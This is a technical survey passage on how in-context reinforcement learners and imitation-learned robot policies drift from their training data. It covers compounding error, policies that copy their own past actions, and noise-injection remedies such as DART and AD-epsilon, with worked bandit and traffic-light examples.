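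Liang and Lai's SARSA transformer is a cleaner test of the mismatch between training and deployment, because they trained it only on correct inputs. During training, the next prompt contains the weights that SARSA computed. At deployment, it contains the model's output instead, and an error in that output also changes the policy that collects the next 20 steps of experience.

Liang and Lai trained the model on 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions, and ran it on 100 new ones. Every ten updates they froze the weights and estimated the return from 32 runs of 50 steps. The model's average return stayed close to SARSA's throughout and approached the best policy's. SARSA also fell short of the best policy, so the model's errors didn't cause the remaining gap.

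One reason for this stability may be that a learning rule tends to correct its own input. Suppose that each update brings any two sets of weights closer together by a factor $\rho$, and that the model's output is wrong by at most $\eta$. The distance $d_t$ between the model's weights and the teacher's then satisfies

$$d_{t+1} \le \rho\, d_t + \eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t \le \frac{\eta}{1-\rho} \quad\text{if } \rho < 1 \text{ and } d_0 = 0.$$

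With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the distance never exceeds 0.1, no matter how long the run is. With $\rho = 1$ it can grow by 0.01 at every update, and with $\rho > 1$ it can grow exponentially. SARSA doesn't guarantee $\rho < 1$, because different weights also lead to different experience. Liang and Lai prove that training converges to the correct update if it starts close enough. This makes $\eta$ small, but the theorem doesn't cover the closed loop.

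The test was also easy. The transition probabilities in these tasks are random, so the agent can reach any state from any other and no action has permanent effects. The discount factor is 0.5, so a mistake matters for only a few steps. A fixed rule outside the network turns the model's output into actions.

Beaussant and Mounsif tried harder tasks, in which simulated robots had to reach a hidden target, push an object to an unknown place, or run at an unknown speed or in an unknown direction. They replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network whose computation grows in proportion to the length of its input, and tested three trained models on ten new tasks each. The model improved within its context on all four kinds of task but came close to the source algorithm only on the simplest.

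Several things could explain that gap. For the running-speed task, they had only 15 training tasks, and the model did well only when its context held the complete (thinned-out) history. With shorter contexts, performance levelled off early. They also added a little noise to the training inputs, which may have steadied the model. Finally, they shortened the records by keeping one training episode in every four to ten, and they report that too much thinning makes in-context learning unstable. Laskin and colleagues had kept one in ten without trouble in a dark-room task.

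### When the training records lack failures

Laskin and colleagues also trained the same transformer on records from experts that had already finished learning. The architecture, the loss and the way of running it stayed the same, but the data no longer showed the learning process. This version failed to explore and learn in most environments. In the ten-armed bandit, it did better than random guessing on tasks from the training distribution, where an odd-numbered arm gave the reward 95% of the time, but it couldn't learn which arm that was.

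The failure doesn't look like compounding error, because the return was low from the first episode and stayed roughly flat instead of falling from a good start. An expert in Dark Room walks straight to the goal because its weights already encode the location, so its records contain no search and no episodes without a reward. After one unsuccessful episode, the model's context is unlike anything in training.

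In a second experiment, Laskin and colleagues tested the model's reaction to a bad history separately from its first steps. They took policies from different stages of the source algorithm's training on held-out tasks, from nearly random to nearly expert, and filled the context with their behaviour before the model acted. Algorithm Distillation improved every policy until it was near-optimal, and did so faster when the starting policy was better. The expert-trained model improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the policy in its context.

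A bad context doesn't have to produce bad behaviour, even in a model that continues the behaviour in its context. The training records in Algorithm Distillation contain many examples of near-random play followed by better play. Expert records contain only episodes followed by similar episodes, so a model trained on them learns to continue at the same level and doesn't learn to change its behaviour after poor results.

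The test's contexts came from the source algorithm, so for Algorithm Distillation they were the same kind of histories it was trained on, but from new tasks. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the model handles a history that no stage of the source would produce, such as the bandit record that opens with the same arm twice. A researcher could test that case by inserting one wrong action into a source history and counting the steps until the model's loss returns to normal.

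Lin and colleagues varied the training histories but always used the best action as the target. In five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of the histories came from Thompson sampling and the rest from pulling arms uniformly at random, with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, with 50,000 histories from each method, the transformer's regret matched that of Thompson sampling for all 200 pulls. At $\alpha = 0$, it did so for only about the first 30.

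The distribution ratio predicts the direction of this result, and the pull counts suggest why the problem starts when it does. By pull 30, a learner that has found a good arm may have pulled it 20 times. Under uniform pulling, the chance that any arm receives at least 20 of the first 30 pulls is about one in five million, so a training set of 100,000 histories will almost certainly contain no such case. A network that has learned to estimate averages from about six pulls per arm must then estimate them from 20 pulls of one arm and two or three of each of the others.

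A mistake isn't needed to set off this mismatch. The better the model plays, the less its history resembles uniform pulling. Extra regret after pull 30 therefore shows that unfamiliar histories are costly, but by itself it doesn't show that one error leads to another. (Thompson sampling is also a modest standard here, since UCB had lower regret on the same bandits.)

### Loss that grows faster than the run

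The clearest sign of compounding comes from policies that imitate a privileged expert in simulated walking and running. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) used three tasks, in which a two-legged walker runs, a dog walks and a humanoid walks. They first trained an expert with access to the complete state of the simulation, then trained a student that saw only the last three observations to imitate it, using either behaviour cloning or DAgger.

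Song and colleagues varied the run length from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs for each length and task. They scaled the rewards so that a complete run earns at most 1, then divided the student's shortfall by its average error in predicting the expert's actions. As runs get longer, this ratio stays flat if the student loses a constant amount of reward per step, and rises if the total loss grows faster than the run length.

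For behaviour cloning, the shortfall rose strongly with the length of the run. For DAgger it rose less, which Song and colleagues attribute to the student's ability to recover. Part of the rise could also have a cause other than compounding error, because a walker earns little until it gets up to speed and so has less to lose in a short run. But the expert and the type of student were the same for both methods, so that effect alone doesn't explain why the shortfall rose more for cloning.

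Song and colleagues suspect that errors compounded because of misspecification. In similar tasks where the student could represent the expert, Foster and colleagues found in 2024 that cloning's performance depended little on the length of the run. This explanation fits the theory of Rohatgi and colleagues, in which the logarithmic loss can amplify misspecification as runs get longer. But the two experiments differ in more than one respect, so the comparison is indirect, and Song and colleagues trained with the squared error, not the logarithmic loss.

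Their theory also shows when a student with memory should avoid the problem. Suppose that an observation identifies the hidden state with probability $1-\delta$ and can be misleading otherwise. If the state changes by fixed rules, each observation adds to the evidence from earlier ones. A student that uses its whole history correctly then loses an amount of order $\delta$ over the entire run, however long. If the student uses only the last $L$ steps, the guarantee for a method closely related to DAgger contains a further term,

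$$2T\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2},$$

where $S$ is the number of hidden states. With $L = 3$, $S = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, after 16 steps. The theory therefore doesn't promise that a student with three observations will avoid growing losses. With $L = 10$, the same term is only about 0.004 after 450 steps.

A longer memory may not help when the hidden state changes at random. Song and colleagues construct a task in which the state is redrawn at every step, so old observations carry no information about it. The gap between any student's behaviour and the expert's then grows in proportion to $\delta T$ until it reaches its maximum. The student may still be doing as well as possible without seeing the state, so a growing gap to an expert that does see it does not prove drift.

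An in-context learner usually has the easier of these two problems. The goal's location in Dark Room and the arms' payoffs in a bandit stay fixed for the whole task, so evidence about them accumulates. The learner loses this advantage if the evidence falls out of its context window, or if it stops taking the actions that would provide more.

### Mistakes that no later action can undo

In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) say a particular danger of sequential tasks is that the agent can reach states it can't recover from. They trained a transformer on expert runs from 12 tasks in MiniHack, a set of dungeon games, then gave it one or more expert demonstrations of a new task and let it play.

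Raparthy and colleagues measured the agent's return on eight new tasks. They also measured its accuracy, the share of steps in demonstrated states on which it took the demonstrated action. This accuracy corresponds to $\ell_f$ because it covers only states that the expert visited. On River-Narrow and Memento-F4, accuracy was high but return was low, which they compare to covariate shift in imitation learning. On Labyrinth and Memento-F2, both were high.

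A single fatal step can produce this pattern, as in the example of the car at the edge of the cliff, so the result doesn't show that later decisions got worse. The test tasks were also different games from the training tasks, and the environment sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of executing the one it chose. Any of these may have caused a poor return.

An in-context learner can still do well on a harsh task. Liang and Lai also ran their frozen SARSA transformer on a cliff-walking task unlike those in its training. The transformer matched SARSA's result to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path. It had learned the update rule almost exactly, so it had few errors to recover from.

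### Which conditions go with drift

| Learner | Training records | Chance to recover | Result when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation, Dark environments | complete learning process of the source | a new episode every 20 or 50 steps | improves, then stays near the ceiling for up to 1,000 episodes |
| The same transformer, expert records | finished experts | the same | roughly flat in most environments |
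| Bandit transformer, LinUCB records | LinUCB | at every pull | close to LinUCB for 200 pulls |
| Bandit transformer, mixed records | half uniform, half Thompson sampling | at every pull | matches Thompson sampling for 200 pulls |
| Bandit transformer, uniform records | uniform pulling | at every pull | falls behind after about 30 pulls |
| SARSA transformer | SARSA's own updates | with every new batch of experience | tracks SARSA on 100 new tasks |
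| Cloned walking controllers | privileged expert | limited | loss grows faster than the run |
| MiniHack transformer, two of eight tasks | experts on other tasks | none from some states | accurate on demonstrated states, low return |

The stable learners had trained on records resembling what they later produced, including the poor early stages, and their tasks kept offering new chances to recover. Such chances were not enough by themselves, because the expert-trained transformer made little use of 1,000 new episodes, and the uniform-trained one did not recover even though it could have switched arms at any pull.

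Most of these comparisons change several conditions at once. The bandit experiment with mixed records comes closest to isolating the effect of the training histories, and the experiments with pre-filled contexts come closest to isolating how a learner reacts to a bad history. The main results for in-context learners give returns or regret but not the two losses at each position, so we can't tell from them whether the error rate climbs during a run or is just high from some point on.

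In the table, only the walking controllers have a measured loss that grows faster than the length of the run, and they aren't in-context learners. They read three observations from the current episode and don't improve from one episode to the next. They also don't read their own past actions, which an in-context learner reads at every step.

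## Why can seeing its own past actions mislead a policy?

In training, the past actions in an in-context learner's input come from the source algorithm or an expert. These actions predict the next one well because competent behaviour changes slowly. For example, a driver who is braking now will almost certainly still be braking a moment later. At deployment, the last action is the policy's own, and a policy that has learned to repeat it also repeats its mistakes. Most of the research on this copying problem comes from robotics, where a policy imitates a single task.

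### A car that never leaves the light

Suppose an expert driver brakes when a traffic light is red and accelerates when it is green. The light changes with probability 5% at each step, so the expert repeats its last action 95% of the time. The learner sees the expert's earlier actions and the output of a camera that gets the light's colour right 90% of the time.

Suppose the expert's last action was to brake and the camera now shows green. The expert braked because the light was red one step ago, so before considering the camera, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is still red. A green reading is 9 times as likely when the light is green as when it is red, which lowers the odds to 19 to 9, still in favour of braking. The best prediction is therefore to repeat the last action whatever the camera shows, and this rule matches 95% of the expert's recorded actions. No other rule scores higher, because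 older camera readings add no information once the last action has revealed the light's previous colour.

Suppose this learner now drives, always taking its most probable action. It waits at a red light, and the light turns green. The camera reports green nine times out of ten, but even then the odds favor braking by 19 to 9 because the last action in the history is "brake", so the car never moves. Over a long run, the learner's agreement with the expert falls from 95% to 50%. A learner that used only the current camera reading would agree with the expert 90% of the time both on the records and on the road, but it would still score lower than the copier in training.

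A learner that kept its camera readings but did not treat its own actions as evidence would put the probability of green at 32% after one green reading and 82% after two in a row, so it would drive off after the second. Sampling actions instead of taking the most probable one helps the copier only partly, because it would leave a green light after about 3.5 steps on average but would also pull out on red about once in every 27 steps of waiting.

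The copier here has learned the expert's records perfectly, so more of them wouldn't help. Ortega and colleagues described this problem as self-delusion. A network can also copy its past actions when a better strategy is available. With a perfect camera, reading the light would score 100%, but a network that has already learned to copy can learn this only from the one step in twenty where copying fails. In that case, more data or a different training method could fix the problem.

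### Copycat agents

The term "copycat problem" comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which also uses a car at a traffic light as its example. Wen, Lin and colleagues expected a policy to copy past actions when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover the past actions from its history. The policy doesn't need to receive those actions directly, because two successive camera frames are often enough to work out what the driver did between them.

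Earlier researchers had found that policies given a single observation often got higher reward than policies given several. The longer histories improved predictions on expert records held out from training, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting.

To look for policies copying their past actions, Wen and colleagues cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each policy two successive observations of the joint positions. They then trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. The network predicted the clones' actions more accurately than the expert's in all six tasks, with squared error about eight times lower for the one-legged hopper and nearly 40 times lower for the humanoid. Some clones of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving. The clones with the most predictable actions tended to earn the least reward, though part of that relation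 may arise because a robot that has fallen over also moves predictably.

Their remedy adds a second network, an adversary, during training. The adversary learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation and the next action the policy should predict. Training penalises the policy's encoder when the adversary succeeds, which removes information about the previous action from the representation, except what the next action already implies. A second penalty limits how much information passes from the encoder to the part that chooses the action.

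With both penalties, the average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on the hopper (the expert earned 1,780) and from 592 to 1,296 on the walker (expert 2,428). On the hopper, using the adversary alone more than doubled the plain clone's reward, even though the error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times higher. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did much better on the walker, at 2,170, but training with the adversary required no interaction with the environment.

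### Latching on to an arm

A policy can keep copying its own past actions even when it receives feedback on them. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a five-armed bandit in which one arm is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it receives a signal, sometimes wrong, of whether the arm was correct.

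One experiment compared two learners computed from Bayes' rule, with no network to train. The first treats the actions in its history as the expert's. The second applies Ortega and colleagues' correction and uses only the signals. Over 2,000 steps, the second learner matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. The first also matched the expert in some settings, but in others it spent the whole run pulling the arm it had first picked at random, and was right only one time in five. A small change in either error rate could move the first learner from success to failure.

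This sharp boundary depends on whether the evidence the learner takes from its own pull outweighs the evidence from the signal. If the expert errs 10% of the time, it pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.025. Each pull therefore multiplies the odds of the pulled arm against any one rival by 36. If the signal is wrong 10% of the time, a negative signal divides those odds by only 9, so a failed pull quadruples the odds of the arm that failed. If the signal is wrong only 1% of the time, a negative signal divides the odds by 99, so they fall and the learner moves to another arm.

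For a learner that always pulls its most probable arm, the tipping point is a signal error of about 2.3%. If the expert errs 30% of the time, each pull is weaker evidence of which arm is correct, and the tipping point rises to about 7%. A less reliable expert makes the learner safer, which agrees with what Swamy and colleagues observed.

Training on the learner's own runs helps because the learner chose those actions without knowing the correct arm, so they carry no hidden information. Swamy and colleagues prove a matching result for the average loss per step as runs grow very long. For on-policy training, such as DAgger, the loss is at most the error rate late in the run times the loss incurred in recovering from a mistake. For training on fixed expert records, the bound sums the errors over the whole run, including early ones the learner could hardly avoid, and on some tasks the learner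 does lose that much.

They also ran simulated robots that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. Letting the policy read the last five steps lowered the return of behaviour cloning but did little harm to DAgger. Swamy and colleagues conclude that interaction is necessary to prevent latching, and their theory supports this for the worst case. But offline training with the adversary of Wen and colleagues can still reduce copying a good deal when the history contains what the policy needs.

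### Losing count of the buttons

Many robot policies now predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. This makes copying past actions less useful, because they are less likely to match actions further in the future. In the traffic-light example, the expert's current action matches its next one 95% of the time, the action ten steps later 67% of the time, and the action fifty steps later 50% of the time, no better than chance.

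In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how chunk length affects what a policy learns from its history. In one simulated task, a robot has to enter the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose positions change in every episode. Since the digit 1 appears four times, the robot has to track how many buttons it has pressed. The researchers trained a classifier to read that number from the policy's internal features, first on expert recordings and then on the policy's own rollouts.

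On expert recordings, policies trained with chunks of 10 and of 50 actions both represented the count well. On their own rollouts, the classifier's error rose 7.2-fold for the short chunks and 2.9-fold for the long ones. Shorter chunks also greatly reduced performance, except when the policy received the count directly, where they made little difference. A policy trained to predict 50 actions but executing only 10 before taking a new observation still did much better than one trained to predict 10. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the network to predict longer chunks.

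Mark and colleagues added a loss that trained the network to predict the count. Its accuracy at this rose on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts it fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven counts. The share of digits entered correctly dropped from 55.5% to 19.0%. The network had learned features that gave the count in clean demonstrations but not once the robot made mistakes. Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and the demonstrations contain few of them.

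Their remedy, Big Picture Policies, shows the policy fewer past frames that could mislead it. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks the wrist camera once a second and marks frames that show task events, such as a newly opened drawer. The policy receives only the current observation and these keyframes, so its input is the same whether the robot needed one attempt or four to grasp something. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy doesn't see keyframes from the last three seconds.

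On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the scores were:

| Task | Current observation only | Several past frames | Past frames, plus predicting past actions | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for keys | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

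The puzzle row gives partial credit, and only 2 of 18 attempts succeeded fully with either of the two best methods. In the marshmallow task, the policy reading several past frames sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, replaying the demonstration regardless of what it held. More data can partly replace keyframes. On the mug task, the policy with ordinary past frames caught up once it had enough demonstrations.

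### Predicting the past as well

The fourth column of that table is past-token prediction, which Torne and colleagues proposed in 2025. The policy predicts both its past and future actions, and at run time a selection step favours predictions that are consistent over time. It seems odd at first that this helps, since Wen and colleagues improved performance by removing information about past actions.

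Mark and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in how much past actions reveal about the task. In the puzzle, a network needs information about which pieces the arm has placed, both to reconstruct the arm's movements and to choose the next move. In the drawer search, the arm pulls back in the same way whether it finds a drawer empty or fails to open it, so predicting the movement doesn't teach the network to distinguish the two cases.

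*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) re-examined the method. Its ordinary long-context policies all predicted past actions, and some still failed. Torne and colleagues had also frozen the image encoder after training it on short histories, which they thought saved memory without affecting performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing contributed to success in most of their tasks, either by itself or together with past-action prediction. On the password task, however, Mark and colleagues had found that freezing lowered the score from 55.5% to 43.5%. Their comparison left out past-action prediction and used a different network, which may explain the disagreement.

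After training close to 200 policies, Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that reading long histories fails less often than earlier papers suggested. With 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 frames, their version of the marshmallow task worked well without keyframes, although on a different robot. With little data the old pattern came back. On a task that involves fitting a square nut over a peg, longer histories lowered the loss on held-out expert data and also lowered the success rate. (Each setting had a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

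### Acting without looking

In open-loop execution, a robot predicts a chunk of actions and executes several of them before it reads the next observation. The usual argument for this is that it limits compounding error. If the robot executes eight actions at a time, a 200-step task has only 25 decisions, so the robot has fewer chances to make a mistake and then react to it.

In August 2026, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation against another in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Human demonstrators pause, hesitate and follow plans, so their actions depend on more than the two latest frames that most robot policies read. Such a policy can't tell whether a pause has lasted one step or fifteen. If it decides again at every step, it may pause forever, while a policy that commits to a long chunk of actions gets through the pause.

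Researchers trained policies on four simulated tasks, with two frames of input and chunks of 15 actions, and varied how many actions the robot executed before observing again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With scripted experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, observing after every action worked best. When the researchers added pauses and hidden plans to one scripted expert, executing more actions between observations was again better.

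Zeng and colleagues tested compounding error on a single task, assembling a table leg, by adding demonstrations and by adding expert corrections. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the simple expert did best when it executed four actions at a time, which fits the compounding explanation. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the preference for longer execution hardly changed. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 corrections, shifted that preference slightly for the simple expert and not noticeably for the one with pauses. The latter's corrections contained the same pauses, so they couldn't have removed the ambiguity the pauses create. Zeng and colleagues expect the result to hold for other tasks, but in a 2025 experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that long execution still helped with a simple expert on a tool-hanging task. Zeng and colleagues suspect that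 this was due to too little data or an unreliable expert.

Longer histories removed the need to execute many actions without a new observation. With 16 or 20 frames, the table-leg policy did best when it executed one or two actions at a time. On a real robot that tips a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-frame policy executed eight actions at a time and succeeded in 75% of 20 trials. The best eight-frame policy executed two at a time and succeeded in 90%. The confidence intervals overlap, and performance fell again at twelve frames.

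A robot may therefore stall because its policy lacks the history needed to predict that it should move, or because the policy has that history and copies the last action from it.

### Rewards and many episodes

In-context learners easily meet both of Wen and colleagues' conditions, since their input includes past actions and good source algorithms repeat themselves. For example, once UCB pulls the worse of two arms less than once every 100 pulls, repeating the last pull correctly predicts at least 98% of its actions, so high offline accuracy is weak evidence that a model can explore.

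How much training encourages a policy to copy its past actions depends on the training targets. When a Decision-Pretrained Transformer trains on histories of uniformly random pulls of five arms, the last pull matches the best arm only one time in five, so copying it does no better than chance. If the histories come from an expert who knows the best arm, the learner faces the same problem as in the latching bandit, and the rewards in its history may not be enough to stop it from copying.

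Algorithm Distillation has better protection because, apart from the source's hidden state, the recorded actions add no information about the arms beyond what the full record of rewards contains. The model can still learn to copy past actions as a shortcut, especially with a short context window. The multi-episode history lets the model try again after each failure, but it also gives it whole episodes to copy, as the expert-trained transformer of Laskin and colleagues apparently did.

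Some of the robot remedies transfer better than others to in-context reinforcement learning. Open-loop execution would make a bandit learner ignore rewards it has already earned, which defeats the purpose of learning in context. Predicting several future actions but executing only one keeps the feedback and might still discourage copying past actions, although it wasn't tested with rewards in the history in any of these robot experiments. The bandit equivalent of keyframes is a table of each arm's pull count and total reward, which hides the order of the pulls. For tasks like Dark Room, someone would have to decide which events to keep.

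Wen and colleagues' predictability measure would work almost unchanged for comparing a source algorithm with its in-context copy. A researcher could run both on the same new tasks and measure how well each one's earlier actions, without the rewards, predict its next action. If the copy's actions are much more predictable than the source's at the same level of reward, the copy is probably relying on its own past choices more than the source did.

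## Does adding noise to the training histories help?

A policy learns to copy its last action when the training histories are so orderly that copying predicts the next action well. It may also respond badly to unusual histories if it saw none in training. Noise can address both problems by putting mistakes into the histories, but the term covers several procedures that train a model to do different things. For example, if UCB's formula selects arm 2 of a five-armed bandit but the noise selects arm 4, the training data depend on where in the procedure the noise is added.

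| Procedure | Arm pulled | Arm in the history | Target action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions during collection, source's choice as target | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Random actions during collection, executed action as target | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupting the record afterwards | 2 | 4, or a blank | 2 |
| Smoothing the target | 2 | 2 | mostly 2, with a small share for every arm |
| Context from a random policy | 4 | 4 | an estimate of the best arm |

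If the noise changes which arm is pulled, the reward recorded next to "arm 4" came from arm 4, but if it changes only the record, that reward came from arm 2.

### Disturbing the expert

Control engineers had long injected random signals into a machine to learn how it responds. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to imitation learning to get some of DAgger's benefit without running the learner. While a supervisor demonstrates a task, the method adds random disturbances to the commands, which push the robot off course so that the supervisor has to bring it back. The learner trains on the commands the supervisor intended, so the disturbances change the situations in the data but not the targets.

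The noise should resemble the learner's own errors, which can't be measured until a learner has been trained. Laskey and colleagues therefore work in rounds. They train a policy on the first demonstrations, measure how it differs from the supervisor, and set the noise for the next demonstrations to match. When the actions come from a fixed list, the best-fitting noise rate is the share of steps on which the policy and supervisor disagree. The trainer can then scale the noise up, guessing that the learner's errors will be larger in use.

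The justification is a bound on the difference between the learner's loss on its own runs and on the noisy demonstrations. If the loss per step lies between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[P_{\text{learner}} \,\|\, P_{\text{noisy supervisor}}\right]},$$

where each $P$ is a distribution over complete runs. Without noise, a deterministic supervisor never takes some of the learner's actions, so the divergence is infinite. Noise makes it finite, but that is a modest achievement. Take five actions, a deterministic learner that disagrees with the supervisor on 2% of its steps, and noise of 2% spread evenly over the wrong actions. Each step adds about 0.126 to the divergence, and after 16 steps the bound exceeds $T$, the largest possible loss. If the learner's slips were themselves random and evenly spread, the divergence would be zero. The method therefore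 fits a learner that slips at random better than one that makes the same mistake every time.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On four simulated walking and running robots, the method matched DAgger. On the humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computation, and the disturbances lowered the supervisor's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the supervisor. Fixed-size noise that was not fitted did poorly.

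Laskey and colleagues also asked four people to teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Plain cloning succeeded 49% of the time. Success rose to 79% with noise scaled to three times the measured error, but was 72% with six times, perhaps because that much noise made the demonstrator's job too hard. Laskey and colleagues expect no improvement when the learner can represent the supervisor exactly and has enough data, the same conditions under which the whole-run theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues protects plain cloning from compounding error.

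UCB would be a convenient supervisor for an in-context learner. Its formula gives a choice for any history, so a trainer can execute random pulls and record what UCB would have done after each one. This loses a little extra reward in a simulator. Adding noise is harder with a source such as A3C, because its network trains on the actions it executes, so the noise would alter the learning process that the transformer is meant to imitate.

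### How far the noise reaches

In the three-armed example, UCB's records never opened with arm 1 twice, so training couldn't rule out the position rule, which pulls arm $t$ at pull $t$. If a random arm replaces UCB's choice with probability $p = 0.2$, about 6% of the records open with arm 1 twice. In those records, UCB chooses arm 2 at the third pull but the position rule predicts arm 3, so the position rule now has a higher loss.

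Noise rarely produces any particular longer departure. With five arms and $p = 0.2$, it produces a particular wrong arm with probability $0.2/5 = 0.04$ at each pull. Five particular wrong pulls in a row have probability $0.04^5$, or about one in ten million. A training set of 100,000 histories has about a 1% chance of containing that sequence at the opening. It may contain the sequence once or twice somewhere, since 200 pulls per history give 20 million starting points, but hardly ever with the same rewards and earlier pulls.

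The drift described earlier, in which a learner neglects an arm for a long time, is even rarer in such data. Once UCB's formula favours a neglected arm, it usually keeps selecting that arm until the arm is pulled. The noise overrides each selection with probability 0.16, so the chance of ten overrides in a row is about one in 91 million. Noise at this level therefore produces short departures from the source's path but almost no long ones.

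More noise covers longer departures but destroys the clean stretches that a good learner will produce. For the same reason, the distribution ratio grows by a factor of 1/0.84 with every pull at $p = 0.2$. Varying the noise across the data avoids much of this conflict:

| Probability of a random arm | Five particular wrong arms in a row | Ten pulls in a row unlike the source's choice | 50 pulls in a row like the source's choice |
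|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 throughout | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 6,100 |
| 0.5 throughout | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 120 billion |
| Falls slowly and evenly from 1 to 0 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 41 |

The last row is an average over all noise levels, calculated on the assumption that the level barely changes within a stretch. It does better than a constant 0.2 in every column. Even so, independent random pulls are unlikely under any schedule to produce a particular systematic mistake, such as pulling arm 3 twenty times in a row while UCB recommends something else.

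### Artificial learning histories

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, used such a falling schedule for a different purpose. Algorithm Distillation requires real learning histories, which meant training thousands of separate agents, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer requires optimal actions. Their method, AD$^\varepsilon$, produces imitation learning histories from a single demonstrator:

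1. Choose a task and a demonstrator that can do it. In the grid worlds this was an oracle that knew where the goal was, and in Watermaze a trained agent.
2. Set the probability $\varepsilon$ of a random action to 1, and let the demonstrator act. At each step, a uniformly random action replaces the demonstrator's with probability $\varepsilon$.
3. Save the observation, the executed action and the reward, and lower $\varepsilon$ slightly after each action.
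4. Collect the last tenth of the data at $\varepsilon = 0$, which made training more stable.
5. Train a transformer to predict the next saved action, as in Algorithm Distillation.

On held-out tasks in Dark Room and in the version with a key and a door, the resulting model performed about as well as one trained on real learning histories. A model trained on expert runs alone did much worse. Starting the noise schedule at 0.5 instead of 1 made no difference, which matters for robots that a fully random policy could damage.

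The model also outperformed weak demonstrators. When Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ early, so that even the best demonstrations contained a lot of noise, the model's average return was 14.08 against the demonstrator's 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 against 1.0 in the key-and-door task, and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze. Random actions are spread evenly, so at any $\varepsilon$ below 1 the demonstrator's own choice is still the most probable one, and a model that takes its most probable action removes the noise. But with a demonstrator at 15% of the best possible return, the data contained few examples of opening the door, and the model failed to learn it.

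The model started with an empty context and filled it with its own behaviour, for 250 episodes in Dark Room and 1,000 in the key-and-door task, and its returns rose and stayed up. But Zisman and colleagues compared returns, not the model's errors on the demonstrator's histories with its errors on its own, so these results don't measure drift. Their comparison with expert-only training can't show whether noise reduces drift either, because the noise also added the searching and unrewarded episodes that expert records lack.

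They also varied the speed at which $\varepsilon$ fell. In the key-and-door task, lowering it over 2,000 episodes per goal worked best, while 200 and 10,000 episodes gave smaller improvements over the demonstrator. Their explanation is that a fast schedule leaves too little exploration in the data and a slow one hides the demonstrator's improvement from a model with a short context. The second part is doubtful, because even at the best speed $\varepsilon$ fell by 0.000007 per action, or about 0.001 over the 160 steps that the transformer could read, which is too little to reveal any improvement. The model may instead have learned to use the evidence in those steps about where the key and door are.

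### Which action should be the target?

The usual objection to noisy histories is that they make the target ambiguous, a tradeoff that Run and Ding also describe. How serious this is depends on which action the trainer saves as the target. If it saves the executed action, with $p = 0.2$ and five actions, the ideal prediction gives 84% to the source's choice and 4% to each alternative. That prediction still has a loss of 0.66 per step, and a model that samples from it departs from the source's choice 16% of the time. If the trainer instead saves the source's choice, as in *DART*, and the source is deterministic, the ideal prediction is certain and the minimum loss is zero.

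The action saved as the training target also determines what a model learns from long runs of deviations. In the falling schedule, runs of ten deviations are fairly common, but almost all of them come from the early, nearly random data, where the next executed action matches the source's choice only about 27% of the time. A model trained on executed actions therefore learns to follow many odd moves with more odd moves. If the targets were the source's choices, the same records would give the model examples of how to recover.

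This can set off the loop described earlier, in which a few pointless moves in the context make a model act like a beginner. Since AD$^\varepsilon$ lowers $\varepsilon$ evenly, all noise levels are about equally common, and the best estimate of the probability that the next step deviates is close to the share of deviations in the context. After 160 steps, this estimate is 5.6% with 8 deviations and 25% with 40. Taking the most probable action instead of sampling breaks the loop as long as the model can still identify what the demonstrator would do. The returns in Dark Room show that any such loop didn't prevent learning there.

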